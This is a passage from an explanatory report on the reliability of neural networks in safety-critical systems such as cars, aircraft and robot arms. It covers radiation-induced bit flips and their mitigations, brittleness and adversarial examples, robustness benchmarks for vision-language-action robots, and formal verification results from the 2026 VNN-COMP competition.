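The value stored before the flip matters too. The top exponent bit is 0 in numbers with a magnitude below 2, so flipping it makes them enormous. In numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, that bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks them almost to zero. *TreeFI* (2026) reports this dependence on the stored value in ResNet8, a small image-classifying network, based on 65,536 single-bit flips for each of two bit positions. The flips were in activations, the values one layer passes to the next. For some stored values, a flip had little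 or no visible effect on accuracy, while for others, flipping the same bit in the same layer caused a sharp drop.

Many networks in small devices store weights as 8-bit integers instead. Each layer has a scale factor, and each weight is the scale times an integer between −128 and 127. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as the integer 50. Flipping its top bit gives −78, or a weight of −0.78, and flipping its lowest bit gives 51, or a weight of 0.51. No single flip can change the weight by more than 1.28, which is half the range.

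Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected damage. If each bit of a B-bit integer weight flips independently with a small probability p, the expected squared error in a unit's sum, measured in integer steps, is approximately

p × (4ᴮ − 1) ÷ 3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where x₁ to xₙ are the unit's inputs. The factor (4ᴮ − 1) ÷ 3 is 21,845 for 8 bits and 85 for 4 bits. This makes 4-bit weights look far safer, but if they cover the same range, each step is 16 times larger and the expected error comes out almost the same. Integers limit the damage mainly because their range is limited.

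The scale factor is a weak point because it is usually a floating-point number, and one flip in it can distort every weight in the layer. Such a flip is unlikely, since in a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, only one bit in 20,000 belongs to the scale or offset. Keeping spare copies of those 40 bits would add very little overhead.

### From one weight to the output

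A wrong weight changes a unit's sum by the weight's error times the input it multiplies, so the error has no effect when that input is zero. Zeros are common because many networks use an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero. This function also limits the effect of a large negative error, since its output cannot fall below zero. In an 8-bit network, rounding removes many small errors. Pooling layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values discard any error that does not change that value.

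Activation functions without an upper limit pass large positive errors on unchanged, and pooling then selects these errors over the correct values next to them. Activation functions with an upper limit are better at stopping them. Bacellar and colleagues found that networks with such functions kept their accuracy at higher error rates.

An error in a weight also spreads further than an error in an activation. Image networks slide the same small grid of weights over the whole picture. If a layer computes results for 100 × 100 positions, one wrong weight enters 10,000 sums for every image. A bit flip in an activation affects a single position at first, and the network overwrites that activation when it processes the next image.

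Whether an error grows from layer to layer depends on the network. In a simple model by Bacellar and colleagues, every layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a fixed factor g and adds a new squared error ν. The total never exceeds 2ν if g is 0.5, but it reaches 1,023ν after ten layers if g is 2.

In the braking car, the final confidence threshold can mask any remaining error. If the threshold is 0.5 and a bit flip lowers every score by 0.03, a person with a score of 0.80 is still detected, but someone in dark clothing at dusk whose score drops from 0.52 to 0.49 is not. The same flip can therefore have no visible effect in a test on thousands of clear images and still stop the car from detecting someone on the road.

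### Particle-beam tests

Researchers mainly study these effects either by putting a running chip in a particle beam or by injecting faults, which means deliberately changing bits in software or in a simulation of the chip. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that a beam comes closer to real conditions but reveals little about how a fault moves through the chip.

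In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a board to a proton beam while it ran ResNet-20, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The board's main memory had no error correction. It completed 8,300 classifications, and the researchers kept the answers for 6,200 of them. Of these, 42 (0.7 percent) were wrong, but all 42 errors came from only two events. The board was also interrupted seven times, and recovery required anything from restarting a process to switching the power off and on.

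In one event, the network classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. It still produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the normal rate. The program kept running, the operating system logged no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed shortly before, but it covered only 0.5 percent of the memory. The wrong answers stopped after 0.9 seconds, and only because the experimenters had scheduled a reload at that point. The example car would travel 18 metres in that time.

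The results allow a rough estimate of how often wrong outputs would occur outside a beam. Memon and colleagues report an effective target area of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres for these events. Multiplying this area by the sea-level flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ events per hour, or 2 FIT. At cruising altitude, where the flux is 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the rate is about 10⁻⁶ events per hour. The estimate treats protons as equivalent to neutrons. It is also based on only two events, so chance alone could make it eight times too high or four times too low.

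A million cars with this board would then together have less than one silent episode a year, well within a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a car's network is larger than ResNet-20 and needs a larger chip, so its rate would probably be higher. An unprotected aircraft computer would exceed a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a factor of a thousand.

*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a similar pattern of long stable periods and sudden failures. The researchers exposed a spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses, to neutrons while it classified handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed at about 82 percent in runs of roughly 20 minutes, but suddenly dropped sharply in two of six runs of about four hours.

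Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, reports neutron tests of a YOLO network, the kind in the example car, on a graphics processor. Switching off the memory's error correction produced about ten times as many silent errors, but the network still detected objects well enough despite the vast majority of them. With correction on, most of the remaining errors changed the detection. These came from the processor's logic circuits, which memory correction does not cover. Correction therefore reduced dangerous errors by less than a factor of ten.

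Whether an error is tolerable depends on the rest of the car. Rech counts small shifts in an object's position as tolerable, but a four-pixel shift made the example car misjudge a distance by 3 metres.

### Fault injection

Injection experiments cover far more faults than beam tests. Bacellar and colleagues randomly flipped bits in small networks for tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords. Networks with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights did no better than random guessing when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. Networks with one-bit weights remained usable with up to about one wrong bit in 1,000.

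Flips in the top exponent bit largely explain the early collapse. The standard network has about 200,000 weights, or 6.5 million bits, when it reads digit images of 784 pixels. An error rate of one in 100,000 flips about 65 of those bits, and on average two of them are top exponent bits. Those two flips produce enormous weights, which may be enough to ruin the network.

Such error rates are also far higher than those natural radiation causes in a car. In a network of ten million 32-bit weights, one wrong bit in 100,000 means 3,200 simultaneous flips. These experiments are useful for comparing designs, but the damage from a single flip is more relevant to cars in use.

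The choice of which faults to inject can make a network look more robust or more fragile than it is. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) tests a way to protect the weights of vision transformers, another type of image network, and reports that it works up to about one wrong bit in 100,000. But the tests leave out the most damaging flip, that of the top exponent bit, because it often produces infinite or undefined values.

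Flipping single bits in stored values is also a poor way to simulate faults in a processor's logic. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, using 63 small test programs. About half of the 600 million wrong values were zeros, typically because a faulty control circuit had prevented a calculation. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 percent had only one wrong bit, and exponent bits were the least affected. Because the study used permanent faults and small test programs, these percentages do not carry over directly to faults caused by radiation or to a complete neural network.

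### Natural tolerance and critical bits

Some researchers argue that neural networks naturally tolerate faults because no single weight matters much. In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) provide evidence for and against this by estimating how much damage flipping the sign bit of each 8-bit weight would do to ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet-20. The most sensitive 1 percent of the weights accounted for 19.5 percent of the total damage, the next 8 percent for most of the rest, and the other 91 percent for very little. A random flip usually does little harm, but the most sensitive weight is at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median one.

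A network can miss a safety target even if most bit flips have mild effects. In a network with 32-bit weights, almost all of them smaller than 2, flipping one of the 32 bits makes a weight enormous, while flipping any of the other 31 has a much milder effect. If upsets occur at 1,000 FIT and all of them hit weights, the severe flip happens 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. That is almost a third of a target of 10⁻⁷ for the whole car and 30 times the aviation figure. Not every severe flip would hurt someone. If it makes the car miss pedestrians, it is dangerous only if one steps out before the weights are reloaded, but if it makes the car detect pedestrians everywhere, the car may brake at once.

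Storing the weights as integers removes these extreme flips, so fault tolerance depends on the number format as well as on the network. A format that leads to fewer errors may still lead to a larger share of serious ones. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites an experiment in which a network with one-bit weights produced 39 percent fewer wrong outputs under faults than a full-precision one, but 12 percent more of its errors were misclassifications.

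An attacker who can disturb a computer's memory can choose which of a neural network's weights to corrupt, and corrupting a small number of them can be enough to ruin the network's accuracy. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent. Such results matter for security, but they are weak evidence of how often random faults cause harm, because radiation is extremely unlikely to hit such a combination of bits by chance.

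### Error-correcting memory and spare copies

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. This takes 12.5 percent more memory, at the lower end of the 12 to 20 percent that Rahaman and Bhunia give for protecting all of a network's weights.

Error-correcting codes deal well with isolated upsets in main memory, but a particle that flips several bits in one word can defeat them. Flips can also accumulate, because some memories correct the value they deliver without repairing the stored one. Memon and colleagues saw the same address reported in nine blocks of their test, which may have been such an unrepaired bit. A computer can prevent this build-up by regularly reading through its memory and writing back the corrected values. Daniels (2026), in *Are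 software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, adds that error-correcting main memory does not protect the registers and caches inside the processor.

Programs can also keep three copies of important data. The landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, did this for all critical values and stored one copy with every bit inverted. If one copy differed from the other two, the software restored it. The inverted copy helps reveal a fault that sets all three to zero. Daniels suspects that missing safeguards, possibly including this one, let an upset disturb an Airbus A320 in October 2025. Three copies of ten million one-byte weights take 30 megabytes instead of 10, which a modern car computer can easily hold.

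According to Tung and colleagues, detecting errors by doing each calculation twice doubles the computation, and correcting them by doing it three times triples the computation. Rech argues that a car has no time to do everything twice because it must process at least 40 images a second, and that duplicate hardware may be too expensive for carmakers.

Triplicating only the most critical parts of a network reduces the overhead of redundancy. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) ranks weights by their contribution to the output. Flipping bits in the top-ranked weights reduced accuracy more than flipping bits chosen by the other methods tested. However, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) point out in *ESupNNet* that engineers need one large fault-injection campaign to identify the critical parts and another to confirm that the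 protection works. After retraining, the ranking may no longer hold.

### Checking values and calculations

Range restriction protects a neural network against very large errors. Engineers record the largest values that each layer produces on normal images, and during operation the program lowers anything above that limit to the limit. If the limit is 6, an activation of 10³⁸ becomes 6. This requires only one comparison per value, but it misses errors within the normal range, including the zeros that made up half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulations. Infinite and undefined values, which are the easiest to detect, made up only 1 percent. An unusual but real scene may also produce values above the limit, and the program then alters correct values.

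Checksums can verify the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in a network. Suppose the program multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62  
4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

These are also the column sums of the product. If a fault turns 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62. A similar check on the rows shows which row is wrong, so the program can subtract the extra 4. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the product takes a billion multiplications, and the two checks add about two million, or 0.2 percent.

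Cano-Páez and colleagues note that this method protects the operations but not necessarily the stored weights. If a bit flip has already turned the 3 in A into a 7, the program computes both the product and the checksum from the wrong number, so they match. Engineers can detect such errors by calculating the column sums in advance from weights known to be correct. The checks still do not cover steps such as pooling, and with floating-point numbers the program has to ignore small rounding differences.

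### Fault-aware training and monitors

Fault-aware training flips bits at random while the network learns, so that the network relies less on any single weight. It adds no work during operation. However, Cano-Páez and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy when there are no faults, uses a lot of energy for large networks, and requires engineers to retrain and revalidate a network they have already trained and validated. It also prepares the network mainly for the kinds of fault that engineers inject during training.

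Rahaman and Bhunia instead add a penalty for highly sensitive weights to the training loss during ten extra passes through the training data. Across nine combinations of network and image dataset, this reduced the number of weights above the original sensitivity threshold by a factor of 5 to 13 and changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. An error-correcting code then has fewer weights to protect. The check bits for the most sensitive 1 percent amount to less than 1 percent of the weight memory.

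Other methods detect faults while the network runs. Cano-Páez and colleagues train a small second network to recognise unusual patterns in the main network's output scores, and report over 90 percent accuracy in detecting single errors. Rahaman and colleagues build counters into the chip that track statistics of each layer's activations. The counters detect up to 98 percent of attacks on image networks, and add less than 3 percent to energy use and about 10 percent to processing time. If the example car's network takes 50 milliseconds per image, the delay is 5 milliseconds, during which the car travels 10 centimetres.

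False alarms may be the larger problem for monitors. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of good images raises a false alarm about every three seconds, while a real upset may not occur in the car's lifetime. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out isolated false ones and still catch a flipped weight, which affects every image until the program reloads it. But waiting for five alarms in a row takes a sixth of a second, and the example car has only a quarter of a second to spare before it must brake.

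## Brittleness under small or unfamiliar changes of input

A car with correct code and undamaged memory can still miss a pedestrian, because its neural network may fail when the view differs from its training images. Engineers call this brittleness. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, writes that it occurs when an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her examples include speech software that recognises a sentence spoken by a New Yorker but not the same sentence spoken by someone from Appalachia, and cars that fail to track the lane when snow covers part of the markings.

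To measure brittleness, one can compare two success rates:

loss from a change = success rate on original inputs − success rate on changed inputs

A test for brittleness must change the input without changing the correct answer. A pedestrian in light fog is still a pedestrian, so a network that stops detecting them has failed. The loss of accuracy depends on the change. A network may lose 1 percentage point in dim light but 60 when someone tilts the camera.

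A brittle network can have a lower average error than one that is not brittle. A network that misses 2 percent of pedestrians in all weather is inaccurate but not brittle. A brittle network might miss 1 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. If one image in 100 shows fog, it misses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.6 percent overall, which is less than the first network's 2 percent.

Brittleness also differs from a coding defect. If the software delivers the colour channels in the wrong order, a programmer can correct the line responsible. With a brittle network, the program does exactly the arithmetic its developers intended, so there is no faulty line to correct.

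A network can be uncertain for good reason. If thick fog hides a pedestrian completely, no method can find them in the image, and a low confidence score is correct. A network is brittle if it fails even though the image still contains enough evidence, for example when a human viewer would spot the pedestrian at once. It may even give its wrong answer a high confidence score, in which case the rest of the software can't detect the error from the score.

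### Attacks, bad weather, odd poses and new places

An adversarial change is one chosen to cause a mistake. Cummings recounts a 2017 experiment in which four black and white stickers made a network read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and another in which changing a single pixel produced a wrong label. In a later article, *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), she mentions a test in which a small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign caused a Tesla to go 85 mph.

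Natural corruption is unintended damage to the image, such as fog, blur or dirt on the lens. Aher (2026) built *DRIVE-C*, a dataset for testing driving software, by applying 12 kinds of simulated camera degradation, each at five levels of severity, to 10 video clips from forward-facing cameras. This produced 600 corrupted clips.

A network can fail to recognise an object in an unusual pose, even when the image is sharp. Cummings gives the example of a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident.

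Distribution shift means that the inputs as a whole differ from the training data. The National Academies report that networks trained on images from one MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from others. They also describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions won easily.

A network trained on German traffic signs was less accurate on signs from other countries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correctly classified 96.5 percent of German test images, 88.2 percent of Belgian ones and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones, counting only types of sign that also occur in the German set. The error rate on Chinese signs was about five times the rate on German signs, although part of the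 difference may come from the mix of signs, since only 15 of the 43 German types have a Chinese counterpart.

### How tiny changes add up

A network with a single unit is enough to show why adversarial changes work. Its score is the weighted sum of its inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each brightness value by at most 0.01. This is about 2.5 of the 255 steps between black and white, too little for most people to notice. The attacker darkens every value that has a positive weight and brightens every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but all of them push in the same direction:

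150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

Many networks convert such a score s into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3 percent. Random noise barely changes the score, but the attack lowers it to −10 and the confidence to 0.005 percent. The attack is √150,000, or almost 400, times as effective as noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. A network that passes a test with random noise may therefore be highly vulnerable to an attack.

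Fog lies between these cases because it brightens most of the image. If 51 percent of the weights are positive and 49 percent negative, they add up to 30, and brightening the whole image by 0.3 raises the score by 9. If the proportions are reversed, the score drops by 9 and the model no longer detects the pedestrian. Fog matches the signs of the weights poorly, but it still has this effect because the change in brightness is 30 times as large as the attacker's.

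Real networks have many layers and are not linear, but if their units replace negative sums with zero, they behave exactly like the linear example until a change is large enough to switch some unit on or off. An attacker with a copy of the network can find the worst direction with the same calculation used in training, but computing how the loss responds to each pixel instead of each weight. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel once in the harmful direction, and projected gradient descent does so in many small steps.

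The linear account does not explain the overturned motorcycle, because that image differs greatly from the training images. Cummings's explanation is that networks build objects from patterns of edges and lack the expectations people use to fill in missing parts. Her description fits the first layers of an image network better than the later ones, which respond to larger shapes and whole objects.

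### Shortcuts

Training reinforces a network's use of any cue that lowers the loss, even if the cue has little to do with the object. Researchers call reliance on such incidental cues shortcut learning.

Suppose that 95 percent of the pedestrians in the example car's training images are on zebra crossings. The stripes are large and look much the same everywhere, whereas people differ in clothing and posture. Suppose the trained network adds 3 to the score for a human outline and 2 for stripes nearby, and reports a pedestrian when the score is 4 or more. It finds everyone on a crossing but misses everyone who crosses elsewhere. If the test images come from the same streets, it finds 95 percent of the pedestrians in them, and that figure doesn't show that the network relies on the stripes. Developers would have to test it on images with the stripes erased, or on photographs of people away from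 crossings, to discover the problem.

Shortcuts may also explain some failures under distribution shift. The National Academies note that networks for diagnosing pneumonia do badly on images from other hospitals. An image can contain marks or reflect settings peculiar to one hospital. If that hospital treats sicker patients, these features correlate with the diagnosis even though they don't show the disease.

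### Driving perception in 2026

*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) notes that the 2024 RoboDrive contest showed that leading driving-perception networks were vulnerable to common corruptions and sensor failures. Researchers have since made their tests stricter. *RESBev* (2026), which deals with networks that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings, uses five disturbances in training, including fog, excessive brightness and missing frames. It then tests the network on those five and five others, such as snow, darkness and a dead camera. The additional tests matter because a network can learn to cope with simulated fog without coping any better with snow.

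In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator was investigating about 3.2 million Teslas after nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was on in each crash. Sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek. The regulator also demanded an internal document that it thinks may show Tesla knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone.

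Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. Some of the crashes may also not be cases of brittleness. Strong glare can wipe out part of an image, and even a perfect network could not find a pedestrian there. The remedy in that case is another sensor or a lower speed, whereas better training might help if the pedestrian was still visible.

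### Robots that see and follow instructions

Researchers have much more detailed figures for robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs arm movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The best open models succeed in 93 to 98 percent of attempts.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven aspects of these tasks: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. Modest changes to the viewpoint or the starting position reduced the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Changing the instruction made little difference, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore it completely. This looks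 like a shortcut, since the objects on the table can be enough to identify the task.

Newer models do much better. *E0.5* (2026) reports that a model trained only on the standard tasks succeeded in 88.8 percent of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 percent for another such model, compared with 96.75 percent on the standard tasks. The 88.8 and 80.0 percent figures are averages over very different kinds of change. The table also includes the models from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

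| Source of the model | Success with changed lighting | Success with a moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| *E0.5* | 98.5% | 84.4% |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 98.3% | 69.7% |
| *RoboSeed* | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 87.0% | 9.8% |
| *ΔWAM* | 86.8% | 60.9% |

All five models cope better with changed lighting than with a moved camera. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* suggests this is because new lighting doesn't change the movement the arm has to make, while a new viewpoint or starting position changes how that movement relates to what the camera sees. The example car has a similar weakness because it estimates distance from the position of a person's feet in the image. If a replacement windscreen leaves the camera tilted by half a degree, the network may still find every pedestrian while the software misjudges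 their distance.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's equipment and setup. They turned and moved cameras, wore down gripper pads, miscalibrated the arm and changed how often it received commands, each at five levels of severity. Nine models made 881,500 simulated attempts. For the eight models that could do all the tasks, average success was 93.2 percent with normal equipment, 91.4 percent at the mildest level, 76.7 percent at the middle level and 50.9 percent at the highest. The researchers turned the main camera by 2 degrees at the mildest level and 25 degrees at the highest.

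Adding noise to the arm position that the models received did not lower their success rate, which was 93.1 percent, apparently because they locate the arm by sight. The controller that moves the arm still uses the position, though. When Cui and colleagues gave one model's controller readings that were off by about 2 centimetres, the model's success rate fell from 96 to 47 percent. A network can thus be robust to errors in an input because it ignores that input, even when another part of the machine depends on it.

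These experiments took place in simulation, with one type of arm and one change at a time. A real robot may undergo several changes at once, such as an aging gripper and a loose camera.

### Broader data and adversarial training

Developers can reduce brittleness by training on more varied images, either collected or made by adding fog, blur and tilt to existing ones. This works for the changes the images include. Cui and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, one of which had also trained on LIBERO-Plus variations. The extra training raised the success rate from 70 to 87 percent when the camera pointed in a different direction, and from 59 to 79 percent when it stood in a different place. On the faults that did not affect the main camera's view, the two models' success rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

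Cummings calls the endless collection of examples "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because every new sensor and every new condition requires more data. Counting the possible conditions supports her view. Twelve kinds of degradation at five severities make 60 versions of each image, and combining any two kinds makes another 1,650 (66 pairs × 25 combinations of severity). These totals leave out unusual poses and objects nobody thought of. Developers don't need to train a network on every combination if it generalises from some of them, but they can find out whether it does only by testing it on changes they left out of training.

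Adversarial training includes the worst changes instead of typical ones. For each training image x, the program first searches for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Written as a formula, it looks for the weights that minimise

average over images of [ largest loss(x + δ), where no pixel changes by more than ε ]

Developers choose the limit ε. The search adds a lot of computation to training, since an attack with ten steps adds about ten passes through the network for every image. It also misses some harmful changes, so a network that resists the attacks used in its training can still fail against a stronger one. Certified training goes further by calculating an upper bound on the damage any permitted change could do and including that bound in the loss.

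Making a network more robust usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks with certified training on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 percent of these photographs correctly. When changes were limited to 2 brightness steps out of 255, the more robust of two networks classified 83.5 percent of the unchanged photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, a verification program could also prove that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. With a limit of 8 steps, a change that is still hard to see, these figures dropped to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

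The linear example shows why making a network more robust lowers its accuracy. Halving all the weights would halve the effect of an attack, but it would also halve the score, so the network would be no more robust. It has to rely on fewer pixels with stronger evidence and give up thousands of faint cues. Those cues help it classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse every one of them.

### Proofs about a region of images

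Developers cannot test every possible variant of an image. If each of a photograph's 150,528 brightness values can shift by up to two steps in either direction, the photograph has 5^150,528 possible variants, a number with more than 100,000 digits. Formal verification covers all of them at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the property that researchers study most, called local robustness. Given an image x₀ that shows an object of class c, the network must assign class c to every image x whose pixels are all within ε of their values in x₀.

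A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, calculates ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of each pixel and works out the range of each unit, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the threshold, the property holds for the whole region.

Simple ranges become too wide when a verifier combines them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, a and b, that both lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b and another a − b, so each result can range from −2 to 2. The next unit adds the two results. Using only their ranges, the verifier calculates that the sum lies between −4 and 4, but b cancels out and the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. Better verifiers avoid this error by tracking how each value depends on the original inputs, but this takes more memory.

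If the ranges are still too wide for a proof, the verifier can pick a unit whose output might be zero or positive, treat the two cases separately, and repeat this for other units. With 50 such units there can be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Verifiers have nevertheless improved a great deal. The 2026 competition included 186 problems about small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Several programs now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The table shows results for the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

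| Network | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, slightly moved camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on more than the number of weights. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which keeps most ranges narrow. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, and the verifier showed that they were not robust in 36 of 45 problems by finding a permitted change that altered the answer. *Veriphi* (2026) reports that a separate attempt to verify a network with 106 million weights, which plans Airbus cargo logistics, succeeded for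 4 of 10 problems.

The competition also included a much simplified version of YOLO, the kind of network in the example car, that worked on 52 × 52 pixel images. The task was to prove that at least one box would keep identifying the same object with enough confidence under any permitted change. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems.

Verifiers have defects too. In the competition's main set of problems, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and another established tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, even though its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it from informal instructions. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. But a false proof would be hard to notice in that set because α,β-CROWN's developers, who compiled it, had left out most images for which an attack could find a counterexample. ACT gave ten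 wrong answers elsewhere.

Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the network in a car rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues note that in borderline cases the answer can depend on the software that runs the network. If developers later convert the weights to 8-bit integers, they have a different network and need a new proof.

### Robust and wrong

Local robustness means only that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" is therefore perfectly robust. Local robustness is useful if the original answer was correct, and someone has to check that by looking at each image in a proof.

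The regions are also tiny compared with ordinary changes on the road. Suppose a person in a dark coat (brightness 0.2) stands in front of a light wall (0.7). If they move sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat change by 0.5, 50 times the limit of 0.01 in the linear example. The new image lies far outside the region, so the proof does not apply to it.

The indoor problems in the table show the same gap for camera movement. They allow rotations of around 0.00025 degrees or shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre. The mildest camera rotation in Cui and colleagues' robot tests is 2 degrees, about 8,000 times as large.

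Engineers would like to prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can describe that set of images in terms of pixels. One partial solution is to use a second network that generates images. In another group of competition problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates roughly the right distance from the picture across a range of these five inputs. The winner proved this for 8 of 21 problems and disproved it for 12. Such a proof covers changes much more natural than a shift in brightness, but it applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. It would not cover a trailer with a bicycle rack, for example, if the generator never produces one.

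A network that recognises everything correctly is not enough to make the car safe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements over time, so a proven property of a network helps only if engineers can connect it to those requirements. For instance, the simplified YOLO property holds if a box still identifies the object with enough confidence, but the example car can judge the distance only if the box is also in the right place.

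### Whether larger models solve the problem

Cummings's examples predate foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Brittleness may have resulted mostly from small networks and narrow data, and may now be disappearing as networks grow and their training data broadens.

Recent robot results provide considerable support for this, and claims that learned perception cannot cope with a changed scene are out of date. In October 2025, modest camera changes could push success below 30 percent. A year later, *E0.5* reported 84 percent success on the same set of tests, and its failure rate under lighting changes was down to 1.5 percent.

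Size does not seem to be the only reason for differences in robustness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes them to how a model passes visual and language information to the part that controls the arm, not to the underlying vision-language model. Cui and colleagues found a similar effect with X-VLA, which outputs the position the arm should reach instead of the next small movement. Miscalibrating the arm lowered X-VLA's success rate only from 97.6 to 96.8 percent, probably because the model can keep correcting towards a fixed goal. Moving the main camera lowered it to 29.5 percent.

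Good results on a known list of changes are also weak evidence of how a model will handle other changes. The model with extra training on LIBERO-Plus did better on the camera changes covered by that training but no better on a miscalibrated arm. The best of the nine models in that comparison dropped from 96.9 percent with normal equipment to an average of 84.6 percent across the equipment changes. The comparison did not include *E0.5*, which may generalise more widely.

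How much brittleness is acceptable depends on the task. A robot that drops a bowl in 1.5 percent of attempts can pick it up again, but the example car has only a quarter of a second to spare. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable but argue that it is not assurance, because it gives no justified upper limit on how often the system will fail. Success rates in a simulator cannot provide that limit, since nobody knows how often each simulated change will occur on real roads or what other changes will occur there.

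Formal proofs are not yet available for the largest models either. The model in *RoboSeed* contains a vision-language network with four billion weights, about 50,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the verification competition. Memory is a major obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors, but this reduced a verifier's peak memory use by only 34 to 39 percent. For now, developers who choose a large model for its robustness have to rely on tests to show that it is robust.

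## Limited understanding of the situation

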